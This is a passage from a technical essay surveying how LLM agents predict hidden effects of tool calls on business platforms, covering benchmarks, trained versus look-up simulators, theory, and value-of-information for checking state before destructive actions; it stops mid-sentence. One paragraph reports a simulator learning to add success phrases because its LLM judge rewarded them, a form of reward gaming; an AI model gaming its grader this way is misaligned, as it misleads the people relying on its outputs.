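The first tests of web agents used a much simpler question. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) recorded people carrying out 100 user instructions from WebArena, a benchmark built on simulated websites. They then showed a model a page and the person's next action, and asked it to choose the resulting page from two candidates. The wrong candidate was a similar-looking page from the same session. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 54.75%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a companion test, the models had to pick the person's action out of ten. GPT-4o was right 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% when it also saw where each action led, so better predictions would have helped it choose.

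These results are now mainly of historical interest. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two-page test on WebArena and on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and three models scored between 77% and 86%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been close to chance in the earlier test, scored 81%. Because the same model took both tests, the two versions probably differed in difficulty.

The models did worse on longer predictions. When Mei and colleagues asked them to plan a whole task, only 50–65% of the plans matched the documented procedure. That rose to 85–95% when the models could look up tutorials. A large gain is unsurprising because the reference procedures also came from tutorials, but it shows that much of what the models lacked was information they could look up.

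Choosing between two pages is also easier than writing down what will change. In *From Word to World* (2025), models had to produce the next state. Open models trained on recorded transitions reached 99% and 98% accuracy in two text-based environments, but their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 49% on tool replies. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier test on text games in which changes driven by the environment were particularly hard to predict. Workflows on a business platform make changes of this kind, and most of these changes never appear on the page.

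### World of Workflows

World of Workflows (Gupta and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether agents can predict and handle such changes. It runs on a ServiceNow developer instance, a free sandbox filled with mock data, and covers users, support incidents, assets, knowledge articles, catalogue items and expenses. The agent acts through 108 MCP tools. More than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows operate behind these tools. The rules usually make immediate changes within a table, while the workflows can run through several steps and systems.

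In the benchmark, the agent must respect ten constraints written by domain experts. One forbids giving an asset to a user whose clearance is below the level the asset requires. In the earlier clearance example, the first assignment lowers the user's clearance, so the second assignment, which would have been allowed before the first, breaks this constraint. Nothing in the replies shows the violation.

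The 234 tasks are of four kinds:

| Task | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Audit prediction | 67 | predict the database changes that one to five calls cause |
| Action prediction | 67 | work out from the changes which calls caused them |
| Constraint understanding | 50 | find the violated constraint and the responsible call in a recorded run |
| Agentic tasks | 50 | carry out a job of about 13 calls without violating a constraint |

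For the last two kinds, Gupta and colleagues compared observations containing only the ordinary tool response with observations that also included a log of the database changes, including those that hidden workflows made. They left many system tables out of the logs to keep them readable. The logs show what changed but not the rule behind it, and they arrive only after the call, so the agent still faces hidden state.

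The table shows the share of agentic tasks in which each model reached the goal, and the share in which it did so without violating a constraint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025 and the other three models from November 2025.

| Model | Goal reached, responses only | Without violation, responses only | Goal reached, with logs | Without violation, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
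| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With 50 tasks, each one counts for two percentage points, so the differences between models in the "responses only" columns mean little. The difference between how often a model reaches the goal and how often it does so without breaking a constraint is much larger. With tool responses alone, Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 16 tasks but broke a constraint in 14 of them. A test that checked only the goal would have counted all 16 as successes. These figures are totals across the tasks, and measuring how often an agent succeeds at the same task would require repeated trials.

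Predictions of the changes themselves were also poor. Average IoU was 18% for GPT-5.1 and 22% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 22–32% for a single call to 13–15% for a sequence of five. The models predicted the complete set of changes correctly in only 5–9% of cases on average, and never for a single call. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the zero for single calls may be due to the set-up, which gave no initial state at the first step. A match requires the old value of the field as well as the new one, and a model that has not seen the record can only guess the old value. If so, part of the low score comes from hidden state rather than a failure to understand the platform.

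GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 predicted far too few changes, missing, for instance, that creating an incident also writes to a metrics table. Gemini 3 Pro predicted about the right number of changes, but often the wrong ones. Some predictions named the right field but gave its value in the wrong format, such as "0" instead of "False". All three models scored above 50% IoU on user management and did badly on knowledge articles and catalogue items.

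When the models had to infer a call from the changes it caused, they named the right tool 78–82% of the time but got the whole call right only 18–28% of the time. They often gave a readable name where the call needed an internal identifier. In 73.5% of the failures on the user identifier, they gave the username, and in 91.2% of the failures on the incident identifier, they gave the incident number. These mistakes have little to do with hidden workflows, and a tool that accepted either form would prevent them.

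### Missing information or weak inference

The logs raised every model's success under constraints, so missing information explains some of the failures. But the best result with logs was only 30%. The agentic tasks can't establish that the remaining failures came from failing to draw the right conclusion from facts the agent had, because an agent with logs still doesn't know the rules. It may have to assign a fourth asset to learn that doing so lowers a clearance. A violation also counts against the agent even if it notices and reverses the change.

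The results fit this explanation. With logs, Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 29 tasks instead of 16, but it broke a constraint in 14 of them, the same number as without logs. For the other models, this number changed by at most three. The agents generally didn't try to reverse violations.

The constraint-understanding tasks separate the two causes better, because the run is already over and the model only has to find what went wrong. Accuracy was 4–6% with tool responses alone and 24–42% with logs. The logs usually contain the evidence, so most of the remaining errors are probably failures of inference. Gupta and colleagues found the models very accurate on runs with one violation and much weaker on runs that combined several. The combined runs averaged 109,000 tokens, compared with 53,000 for the simple ones, and the relevant change is easy to overlook in so much text. The models also recognised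 none of the agentic tasks that were impossible under the constraints, although the prompt asked them to report such cases.

Comparing models' scores with and without the rules measures the effect of missing information more directly. In a related test by Nair and colleagues, models scored 38–51% IoU with the business rules in the prompt and 7–12% without them.

Newer runs on World of Workflows support the same conclusion. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for GPT-5.6-Terra, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Plain agents completed 20–35% of tasks without a violation, compared with 2–8% for the January models. However, Gao and colleagues used only 20 of the 50 tasks and scored them with their own set-up, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better models.

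Their full system completed 65–80%. It tracks the current state, uses code to check each proposed call against the constraints, and stores hidden rules that it has inferred from earlier runs and confirmed by experiment. To see which part mattered most, they removed the parts one at a time from the GLM-5.3-Flash version.

| Version | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|
| Full system | 75% |
| Without the check in code | 70% |
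| Without the record of the current state | 65% |
| Without the hidden rules | 40% |

Removing the rules led the system to complete seven fewer of the 20 tasks, while removing either of the other parts led to one or two fewer. The sample is small. The test tasks are also variants of those the system learned its rules from, so the gain would probably be smaller on unfamiliar workflows. Still, missing rules account for the largest measured share of the failures. Even with the rules, every model failed at least a fifth of the tasks. Faulty inference can't explain all of those failures, because a few of the stored rules were incomplete.

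### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Asking for predictions works only if the agent can state what it expects, and an agent might act on knowledge it never puts into words. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* how to recover such knowledge from the agent's choices alone. They prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) must encode an approximate transition function.

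To estimate the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, the tester gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. Both require the agent to return to s and take action a a total of n times. One way succeeds if s′ follows at most r times, and the other succeeds if it follows more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them, and a capable agent chooses the one more likely to succeed. The tester repeats the test with different values of r and notes where the agent's choice switches.

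Suppose P is 0.7 and n is 10. For r = 6, "at most 6" has probability 0.35 and "more than 6" has 0.65, so the agent picks "more than". For r = 7, "at most 7" has probability 0.62, so it picks "at most". From this switch, the tester can infer that P lies between about 0.65 and 0.74 without asking the agent for a probability.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success has to be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The error of the recovered probability P̂ is then bounded by

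|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.23 for n = 10 and 0.07 for n = 100, so agents that can handle longer goals must have more accurate models. The guarantee is weak for rare outcomes. If P is 0.01, the bound for n = 100 is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent's model may give the outcome zero probability. Richens and colleagues prove that there is no guarantee for an agent that considers only the immediate result of each action, because such an agent can choose perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

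They tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely and so did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses this uneven performance by deriving a separate guarantee for each transition from how well the agent does on goals that involve it. This is closer to ServiceNow, where the same model may predict changes to users fairly well and changes to knowledge articles badly.

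The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which is its most important restriction for tool-using agents. When workflows are hidden, the theorem doesn't show that an agent that does well on office tasks must have learned how the office software works. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. They also assume that every state can be reached from every other and that transition probabilities stay fixed. Both assumptions are doubtful for business software, because calls can delete things permanently and administrators keep changing the rules.

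*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. However, the goals in the proof refer to the real state, whether or not the agent can see it, so an agent would have to be good at bringing about a certain number of clearance changes even if no reply ever mentioned them. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to observations, because an agent can then be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, the purge tool returns "purge completed" for either database, so an agent trained or selected on that reply can get a perfect score without learning which database it has cleaned.

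## Supplying the missing rules: training a simulator or reading the live system

When the replies to an agent's calls don't reveal the hidden rules, a developer can train a simulator on records of past calls and the changes they made, so that its weights encode the rules. The developer can also let the agent read the rules and records from the live system just before each prediction.

### The case for each approach

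A trained simulator works without access to the live system, which helps when the system belongs to another company or the agent lacks permission to read its configuration. Training can also capture patterns that nobody wrote down, such as how a program words its error messages or how one failed command affects the next.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained two simulators on more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including MCP tools, command lines, web search and phone apps. Given the history and the agent's next action, the simulator predicts the environment's reply. An LLM judge scores the prediction out of 100 by comparing it with the real reply. To test whether training carries over between environments, the team put another model through the final training stage on command-line data alone. Its score rose by 14.2 points on command lines,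 and also by 11.8 on search, 11.5 on software projects and 5.0 on MCP tools.

On the full test, the larger simulator scored 58.7, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.4 and 54.7 for the model it was built on. These scores are lenient about hidden state. For facts that existed before the run, such as the version of an installed program, the judge checked only that the predicted value was plausible, because the simulator had no access to the real one. Agents also learned less from simulated practice when the simulator lacked a detailed description of the starting state.

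During training, the simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" because the judge gave them higher scores. The team countered this with stricter judging and some checks in code. The same bias towards success messages is worth checking for in any simulator trained this way, since it is most harmful when a call is about to go wrong.

Rules differ between customers and keep changing, which favors reading the live system. If an administrator adds the clearance workflow on Monday, an agent that queries the active rules on Tuesday will find it, while a trained simulator needs new recordings and more training. But reading the rules adds time to every prediction and requires permission, and the agent still has to work out what the rules will do.

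### CascadeBench: the data and the test

In May 2026, Nair and colleagues, at ServiceNow and the research institute Mila, compared the two approaches on the same predictions. For training data, they set up 64 artificial companies on live ServiceNow installations, drawing on 1,596 patterns of business rules from six industries. They executed tool calls in isolated sandboxes and took the changes from the platform's audit log. After filtering out noise, they had 27,243 transitions, each with the starting records, the call, the changes and the chain of rules that caused them. The platform produced every result, so the data contains no simulator errors.

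The CascadeBench test uses invented tables, so a model can't rely on what it remembers about ServiceNow's own tables. An LLM designs up to ten tables and a cascade of three to seven rules that a single call sets off. Automatic checks reject faulty scripts and endless loops. The rules that pass go onto a live installation, where the call runs. One log records what changed and another records which rule changed it. The score leaves out timestamps, identifiers and other bookkeeping.

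Nair and colleagues divide effects into three tiers of difficulty.

| Tier | What determines the effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the database schema, with its defaults and constraints | a new user account starts out active |
| 2 | business rules that trigger one another | giving a ticket top priority assigns it to someone, starts a timer and creates an escalation record |
| 3 | the order and timing in which the platform executes rules | two rules write different values to the same field |

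For tier 3, the test covers only conflicts like the one in the table. It doesn't separately measure races between background jobs, because the audit log can't show which job ran first.

The simplest method prompts a model with the records and the proposed call. For the second, Nair and colleagues trained simulators by fine-tuning three open models of 27 to 31 billion parameters on the transitions, using adapters. The third uses a "discovery agent", a model that can make up to 15 lookups with a single read-only query tool. It typically fetches the active rules, the current record, the allowed values of its fields and any service-level definitions, then lists the changes it expects without executing the call. Nair and colleagues also tested the models with all the relevant rules in the prompt, to see how well they would do with perfect lookups.

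### What the comparison found

The table shows average IoU, counting a change as correct only if the table, field and new value all match.

| Model | Without the rules | Looks the rules up | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 32.1% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3% | 29.7% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4% | 31.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, fine-tuned | 10.6% | 21.5% | 50.9% |
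| Qwen-3.6-27B, fine-tuned | 9.7% | 28.8% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, fine-tuned | 12.2% | 12.5% | 41.3% |

Without the rules, every model scored close to 10%, including those trained on transitions. When the four frontier models looked up the rules, their scores improved about 70% as much as when the rules were in the prompt.

Most of the improvement came on tiers 2 and 3. Without the rules, the frontier models scored 56–58% on tier 1, where the schema is enough, but at most 4% on tier 2 and zero on tier 3. With lookups they scored 63–66%, 62–65% and 47–55%. Compared with those scores, having the rules in the prompt made little difference on the first two tiers but raised tier 3 to 56–60%. The tier scores are higher than those in the results table because predictions on tiers 1 and 2 are scored only on the database table and field, not the new value. They also come from just 37 calls.

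Lookups helped less on World of Workflows, which uses ServiceNow's own tables. For single calls, they raised Sonnet 4.6 from 32% to 44% and Opus 4.6 from 40% to 45%, but they raised GPT-5 only from 27% to 29% and barely raised Gemini 3 Pro's score. One likely reason is that models already know something about the standard tables. Another is that the relevant rules are harder to find among several thousand than in a small invented system.

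The fine-tuned Gemma model scored 91.6% on test data of the kind it was trained on, but 41.3% on CascadeBench. Qwen-3.6-27B fell from 82.0% to 40.5%. The models seem to have learned to apply familiar kinds of rules to familiar tables, and much of that skill did not carry over to invented ones. They are unlikely to have relied on memorised, outdated rules, because the prompt included the current rules in both tests. Nair and colleagues also split their data by company, so the 91.6% probably comes from companies Gemma had never seen. The drop therefore shows how a simulator performs on unfamiliar tables and rules. Changing one rule in a familiar installation would test more directly how it performs after an administrator's edit.

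### Why the rules alone are not enough

Even with every relevant rule in the prompt, the frontier models' IoU was only about 40%. Most of the shortfall came from changes the models missed altogether, and some came from predicting the wrong new value. GPT-5 scored 61.5% when only the table and field had to match, and 41.8% when the new value also had to match.

Nair and colleagues examined two cascades by hand. In one, a call marks a supplier's invoice as fully matched, and six rules then change purchase orders, line items, approvals and payments. The log contains 44 changes. The model predicted 22, and 15 were right, so precision was 68%, recall 34% and IoU 29%.

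The model predicted 75–85% of the changes made by the first two rules in a cascade, but only 4–11% of those made by later rules. When a rule created a record, which adds 7–12 changes at once, the model usually predicted three or fewer, or left the record out. When a rule looped over all the line items of an order, the model predicted a change to only one. When two rules wrote to the same field in turn, it predicted the value from the first rule. Two examples are too few to show how common each error is, but none of these errors comes from missing information.

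This is mostly a failure to carry out a long procedure. Code could execute the rules in order without going wrong after the second one, but the discovery agent has no tool for running code. Fine-tuning raised Qwen-3.5-27B from 40.4% to 50.9% with the rules in the prompt, the best result of any model, but the other two models gained only 1.5 and 3.3 points.

### Where fine-tuning holds its own

Fine-tuning also helped when the rules were unavailable but the tables were familiar. On World of Workflows without rules, it raised the three open models' scores from 21–23% to 31–32%. On the invented tables of CascadeBench, the same training added only one to three points. Defaults and common workflows on the standard tables recur from company to company, so a model can learn them from other installations.

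It also suits models that are bad at lookups. The fine-tuned Gemma model scored 12.5% with the query tool and 12.2% without it, so a developer limited to such a model gains almost nothing by letting it search. Putting the rules in the prompt raised the same model's score to 41.3%, so its weakness was in finding the rules.

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Nair and colleagues present run-time discovery as a more robust basis for prediction than training. In the longer version of the paper, they call it a complement to training. The results support the second view, because the highest score came from a fine-tuned model with the rules in its prompt. All the results come from one platform, and other platforms may store less of their logic in readable form.

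### Agentic World Modeling: a simulator that looks things up

A simulator can also do the reading itself. In Agentic World Modeling (October 2026), Li and colleagues use one to try out several plans on a shared system that nobody can copy or reset. The agent works through each plan as a trial run that exists only as text. For every call in a trial run, the simulator goes through these steps:

1. It receives the proposed call and the history of the trial run.
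2. It sends a read-only query to the live system, for example to open a file or look up a record.
3. It uses the result to choose the next query, up to a maximum of six.
4. It writes a short Python program that computes the reply from the retrieved data.
5. It returns the program's output as the predicted observation, and the agent continues its trial run.

Because trial calls never reach the live system, the simulator has to keep track of their effects itself. If the agent deleted a file earlier in the trial run, the live system still contains it. After all the trial runs, the simulator scores them, and only the calls from the best one are run on the live system.

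Li and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks. τ-bench has customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, AppWorld has tasks across nine simulated everyday apps, and OfficeBench has tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email. The table shows the share of tasks that the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed when it chose among 16 trial runs, with each benchmark's subsets combined. The trained simulator is the smaller of the two *Qwen-AgentWorld* models and is built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

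| Source of the predicted replies | τ-bench | AppWorld | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with a fixed selection of data | 26% | 14% | 17% |
| Trained simulator | 63% | 29% | 54% |
| Read-only queries and code | 79% | 45% | 62% |
| Real execution of every trial run | 81% | 81% | 69% |

Reading the live system beat the trained simulator on all three benchmarks. It came close to real execution on τ-bench but remained far behind on AppWorld. Tested on single predictions, the simulator gave the right reply 82.2% of the time on OfficeBench but only 41.1% on AppWorld. Some of the remaining errors vary from one prediction to the next. When the simulator made four predictions for each call and combined them, GPT-5.4's success on AppWorld rose from 65% to 78%. Removing Python lowered success by 4 to 8 points on average.

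The single-prompt method is a weak baseline because its prompt often left out the data it needed. In one example, it predicted that a spreadsheet didn't exist, while the reading simulator opened the file and reproduced the 2,960-character reply exactly. A fairer comparison also gives the simulator six reads and the Python tool, but makes it choose all the reads in advance. On the hardest AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 6% with the single prompt, 38% with reads chosen in advance and 54% with reads chosen one at a time, so most of the gain came from reading at all.

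The size of the second gain needs confirmation. In seven of the eight task groups, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen model solved exactly the same number of extra tasks when they chose reads one at a time. Such a match would be surprising in independent runs, and Li and colleagues don't explain it.

All six of the paper's published examples also involve predicting the reply to a read-only call. The simulator can often answer these by making the same call. Predicting what a write will trigger is harder, and the paper gives no separate accuracy for it.

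### How much choosing reads one at a time can save

Li and colleagues prove that the order of choosing can make a large difference. In their example, a customer's record shows which account to inspect, the account shows which policy applies, and the policy points to the exception that decides the outcome. With D such lookups, each points to one of K equally likely records, and only the last record contains the answer.

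With K = 10 and D = 3, the answer could be in any of 10³ = 1,000 places. A simulator that follows the pointers makes at most D + 1 = 4 reads, one for each lookup and one for the final record. A simulator that chooses M reads in advance has at most an M/1,000 chance of including the right record, or 0.6% with six reads.

To turn this into a general bound, let the final record contain β random bits, and let δ be the acceptable error rate. A standard result from information theory, Fano's inequality, then gives

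error ≥ 1 − M/Kᴰ − 1/β

and keeping the error at or below δ requires

M ≥ (1 − δ − 1/β) Kᴰ

For a 20-bit answer and a 10% error rate, this is (1 − 0.1 − 0.05) × 1,000 = 850 reads, compared with 4.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the proof describes a worst case. It assumes that nothing hints at where the answer is, whereas real records have names and types that narrow the search. It also assumes that each record takes a separate read, although a single database query can return thousands of records or follow all three links at once. The bound is of little use for small facts. For a yes-or-no answer, β is 1 and the bound falls below zero, because a guess is already right half the time. In the purge example, the tool's description names the setting, so there is no chain to follow and one read, chosen in advance, is enough.

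### Whether safe and sufficient read access exists

The discovery agent and Agentic World Modeling both depend on queries that change nothing, so someone has to sort a system's calls into reads and writes. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pauses before every write while a second model checks the proposed call against the live system. On AppWorld, *ACCORD* identifies writes by the HTTP method, the part of a web request that indicates whether it fetches or changes something. Where no such label exists, an LLM classifies each call from its description. Both methods can misclassify calls. Servers don't have to follow the HTTP convention, and a call that looks like a read may change something, as when opening a message marks it as read. MCP's read-only hints are no more reliable.

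The queries also have to reach everything that affects the outcome. A company may let an agent update a table without letting it see the rules attached to that table. Nair and colleagues point out that the discovery agent is then no better than a model prompted without the rules. When a call goes to an outside service, the rules may be stored on another company's servers.

An agent can also ignore what it has read. Jiang and colleagues analysed 30 failed AppWorld runs by GPT-5-mini. In 11, the agent acted without information it needed, and in 10 others it contradicted information already in its history. In 30 failed runs on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the counts for these two errors were 8 and 20. Their checking model therefore looks up missing facts and repeats relevant ones from the history. The model and a prompt that tells the agent to explore first together raised GPT-5-mini's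 success on the harder AppWorld tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%.

A simulator meant to prevent harm should return the predicted changes along with the predicted reply, as the discovery agent does. If it reads the purge setting but returns only the reply, the agent making the call still has no information about which database the call would clean.

### Simulators that correct themselves

If nobody can read the rules, a simulator can still learn by comparing its predictions with what happens. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, WorldEvolver, that does this without retraining the model. WorldEvolver stores every action together with the observations before and after it. For a new action, it retrieves the five stored actions with the most similar wording and adds them to the simulator's prompt. When a prediction is wrong, an LLM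 writes a general rule to prevent the error, and the prompt includes that rule from then on. The agent sees a prediction only if the simulator gave the predicted words a high enough probability.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments. The table shows how often the simulator, running on the open model Gemma-4-26B-A4B, predicted the next observation exactly.

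| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Written rules only | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Stored transitions only | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Both | 52.9% | 51.6% |
| Both, erased before each run | 43.9% | 20.7% |

Stored transitions account for most of the gain. Some of that gain is only in wording, because a model that has never seen the game's replies can't reproduce them exactly. Once the stored transitions were present, written rules helped much more in ScienceWorld than in ALFWorld, and erasing the memory also hurt more in ScienceWorld. Better predictions improved the agent's success only modestly, and with GPT-5.4-mini the agent did worse with the simulator than without it in two of four settings.

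The design has weaknesses in handling hidden state. It retrieves past actions by their wording alone, so it treats a purge under one setting the same as a purge under another. It may also be slow to drop outdated rules. Each rule starts with a score of 1, and each contradiction subtracts 1 divided by the number of stored rules. With 20 stored rules, an outdated rule stays in the prompt until 20 contradictions have reduced its score to zero.

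*COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retrains the simulator and the agent together over three rounds. The agent drafts an action, the simulator predicts the result, and the agent keeps or revises its draft. The real result then becomes training data for the simulator. A second copy of the simulator, which sees the real result during training, guides the first one word by word. The agent learns when a prediction is a good reason to revise its draft.

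Simulators are scored only on the facts that an action changed, so they can't do well by copying the old state. An eight-billion-parameter simulator's average F1 score across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, an online shop and a tool-use benchmark rose from 32.7% to 57.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 90.3% with CoMAP. GPT-5.4 scored 89.1% without such training. On ALFWorld, freezing the simulator after its initial training lowered the score by 29.1%, which suggests that a simulator needs fresh data as the agent's behaviour changes. The agent's average success rate was 72.1%, compared with 69.5% for the best earlier method.

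Accuracy falls quickly when the simulator builds on its own predictions. In ScienceWorld, the F1 score of a four-billion-parameter version was 86.1% for one step, 55.4% for five and 32.4% for ten. CoMAP's initial training also needs a sandbox, because it returns the environment to an earlier state to compare two actions.

Neither paper tests what happens when someone changes the rules. Both methods also learn only after an action, and only from differences that appear in an observation. If a workflow removes a user's assets and the removal doesn't appear in the reply, the simulator has no error to learn from.

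### When to choose which

Reading the live system is the better choice when the rules exist as readable records, administrators change them often and the model is good at lookups. All three conditions hold for a frontier model with broad read permissions on a ServiceNow installation. Reading is also the only way to determine a fact that varies between otherwise identical cases. A simulator trained on thousands of companies could at best learn that the purge setting points to the live database in 5% of them, while a single read shows which database it points to at the company in question.

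A trained simulator makes more sense when the agent has no access to the rules, or when it works with standard software whose defaults and workflows are much the same everywhere. It is also useful for practising dangerous tasks without touching a real system. Learning from errors is suitable when the agent can recognise its mistakes from the replies, the mistakes do little harm, and the rules stay the same long enough to be worth learning. It may be the only option for behaviour that isn't set out in any configuration, such as the order in which an engine runs its background jobs.

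A developer who can both read the rules and train a model should do both. Ordinary code can collect the rules, starting with those on the tables a call writes to, then adding those on any table these rules write to, and so on until it finds no more. This avoids the lookups that small models handle badly. CascadeBench scores with the rules in the prompt suggest that such a system would score about 40% with most models and 51% with the best fine-tuned one. To do much better, the developer would probably have to execute the rules in code or in a sandbox instead of asking a model to trace them.

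## Deciding whether to check the state before acting

A single read can show an agent which database the purge setting names, but every read takes time and tokens, so the agent needs a way to tell which reads are worth making.

### The value of information

The value of information of a read is how much better the agent can expect to do if it looks first and then chooses, compared with choosing straight away. Let U be the worth of the outcome, a the agent's options and r the possible results of the read. Then

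VOI = Σᵣ P(r) maxₐ E[U | a, r] − maxₐ E[U | a]

The first term is the average value of the best option for each read result, weighted by the probability of that result. The second term is the value of the best option without the read. If the agent would choose the same option whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the read has no value.

In the purge example, suppose that cleaning the test copy is worth 10, deleting live records costs 1,000, and reading the setting costs 1. The agent gives probability 0.95 to the setting naming the test copy. Its options have these expected values:

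- purge at once: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5
- do nothing: 0
- read the setting and purge only if it names the test copy: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 − 1 = 8.5

Without the read, the agent's best option is to do nothing, which has an expected result of 0. With the read, the expected result is 9.5, so the value of information is 9.5. Subtracting 1 for the read itself leaves 8.5. If the agent would otherwise have purged without checking, reading first improves the expected result by 49.

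A read can also be wrong. Suppose the agent reads a cached copy of the setting, and the copy shows "test" in 2% of the cases where the setting really names the live database. The expected value is then

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000 − 1 = 7.5

When the copy shows "test", the probability that the database is live is 0.001 / 0.951, or about 0.1%, low enough for the agent to go ahead. Each percentage point of error reduces the value of the read by 0.5, so at an error rate of 17% the read is no longer worthwhile. A second source could reduce the error if the agent combines the two results correctly.

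### How the answer moves with the stakes and the prior

| Probability of the live database | Cost of deleting live records | Purge at once | Do nothing | Read first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | −40.5 | 0 | 8.5 | read first |
| 5% | 10 | 9.0 | 0 | 8.5 | purge at once |
| 1% | 1,000 | −0.1 | 0 | 8.9 | read first |
| 0.05% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.0 | purge at once |
| 95% | 1,000 | −949.5 | 0 | −0.5 | do nothing |

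These results follow a simple rule. Let p be the probability of the live database, L the loss from purging it and G the gain from purging the test copy. If purging at once has a positive expected value, a perfect read is worth pL, the expected loss it avoids. If purging at once has a negative expected value, the agent would otherwise do nothing, so the read is worth (1 − p)G, the expected gain it makes possible. The value is always the smaller of the two:

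VOI = min(pL, (1 − p)G)

If a successful action gains 10, a failed one loses 1,000, and reading the state first subtracts 1, the agent does better on average by reading first whenever the probability of failure, p, is between 0.1% and 90%.

The agent needs only a rough estimate of the loss. At a 5% risk, reading first is better than purging immediately if the loss is above 20, so the choice is the same whether losing the live records is a loss of 1,000 or 100,000.

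The probability is harder to get right, and the agent's own confidence may not help much. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, had small open models propose changes to simulated infrastructure and state their confidence in each one. About 87% of the proposals fell in the top tenth of the confidence scale, and the stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating safe proposals from unsafe ones. This is unsurprising, since the models couldn't see the facts that made a proposal unsafe. For destructive calls, a fixed rule that the agent always reads the target first may work better. In the purge example, skipping the read makes sense only if the risk is below one in a thousand, and an agent that hasn't read the target can rarely justify an estimate that low.

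### A procedure for choosing reads

An LLM agent won't usually have all these numbers, but it can follow the same reasoning:

1. List the options, including doing nothing and asking the user.
2. Go through the hidden conditions in the tool's description and keep those that could change which option is best.
3. For each of these, find the cheapest read-only call that would tell its possible values apart.
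4. Make the read that is worth most after its cost, update the belief, and repeat.
5. Stop when no further read could change the choice, or when the possible improvement is too small to pay for one.

The fuller description of the purge tool has three hidden conditions: the setting, the permission and the invoice rule. Step 2 eliminates the invoice rule, because deleting live records is bad enough with or without their invoices. The permission could matter, because if the live database rejects the deletion, the agent can purge safely without knowing the setting.

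Suppose the probability of a rejection is 0.4, as before, and each read lowers the payoff by 1. Reading only the permission gives an expected payoff of 0.4 × 9.5 + 0.6 × 0 − 1 = 2.8. Reading the permission first, and then the setting if the account may delete live records, gives 0.4 × 9.5 + 0.6 × 8.5 − 1 = 7.9. Reading the setting first gives 8.5. The agent then purges if the setting names the test copy and does nothing if it names the live database. It can stop after this one read because neither of the other two conditions would change its choice.

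An agent that judges each read by itself can stop checking too early. Suppose the setting contains only an alias, such as "primary", and another record shows which database the alias stands for. The agent would change its choice only after reading both. It therefore has to consider chains of reads as well as single ones.

### When an agent may conclude that it has seen everything

Some choices depend on something being absent. An agent might be allowed to delete a customer only if the customer has no open orders. A reply that contains no open orders doesn't prove that there are none, because they may be on the next page of results.

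Golden, Etzioni and Weld dealt with this problem in the softbot. If a planner treats every fact it hasn't observed as unknown, it can never establish that it has finished a goal such as "compress every file in this directory", because there might be another file. It may also list the same directory repeatedly, because it can't record that it has already seen everything there. Assuming that every unobserved fact is false would solve both problems, but the planner would then treat any file it hasn't looked for as nonexistent.

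Their solution was local closed-world information, a record that the planner's knowledge of one class of facts is complete. The planner can then assume that any fact of that class it hasn't seen is false, while unseen facts outside the class stay unknown. For example, listing a directory gives the planner complete knowledge of which files are in it, but no information about their contents or about files elsewhere.

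The planner can combine closed classes. If it has a complete list of the files in the directory and the owner of each one, it can also list every file there that belongs to Ann. It has to update these lists as files change. Deleting one of the files leaves the class of Ann's files closed, but moving in a file with an unknown owner reopens it, even though the planner still has a complete list of the files in the directory.

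An agent can apply the same test to a list that a tool returns. It may treat the list as complete if

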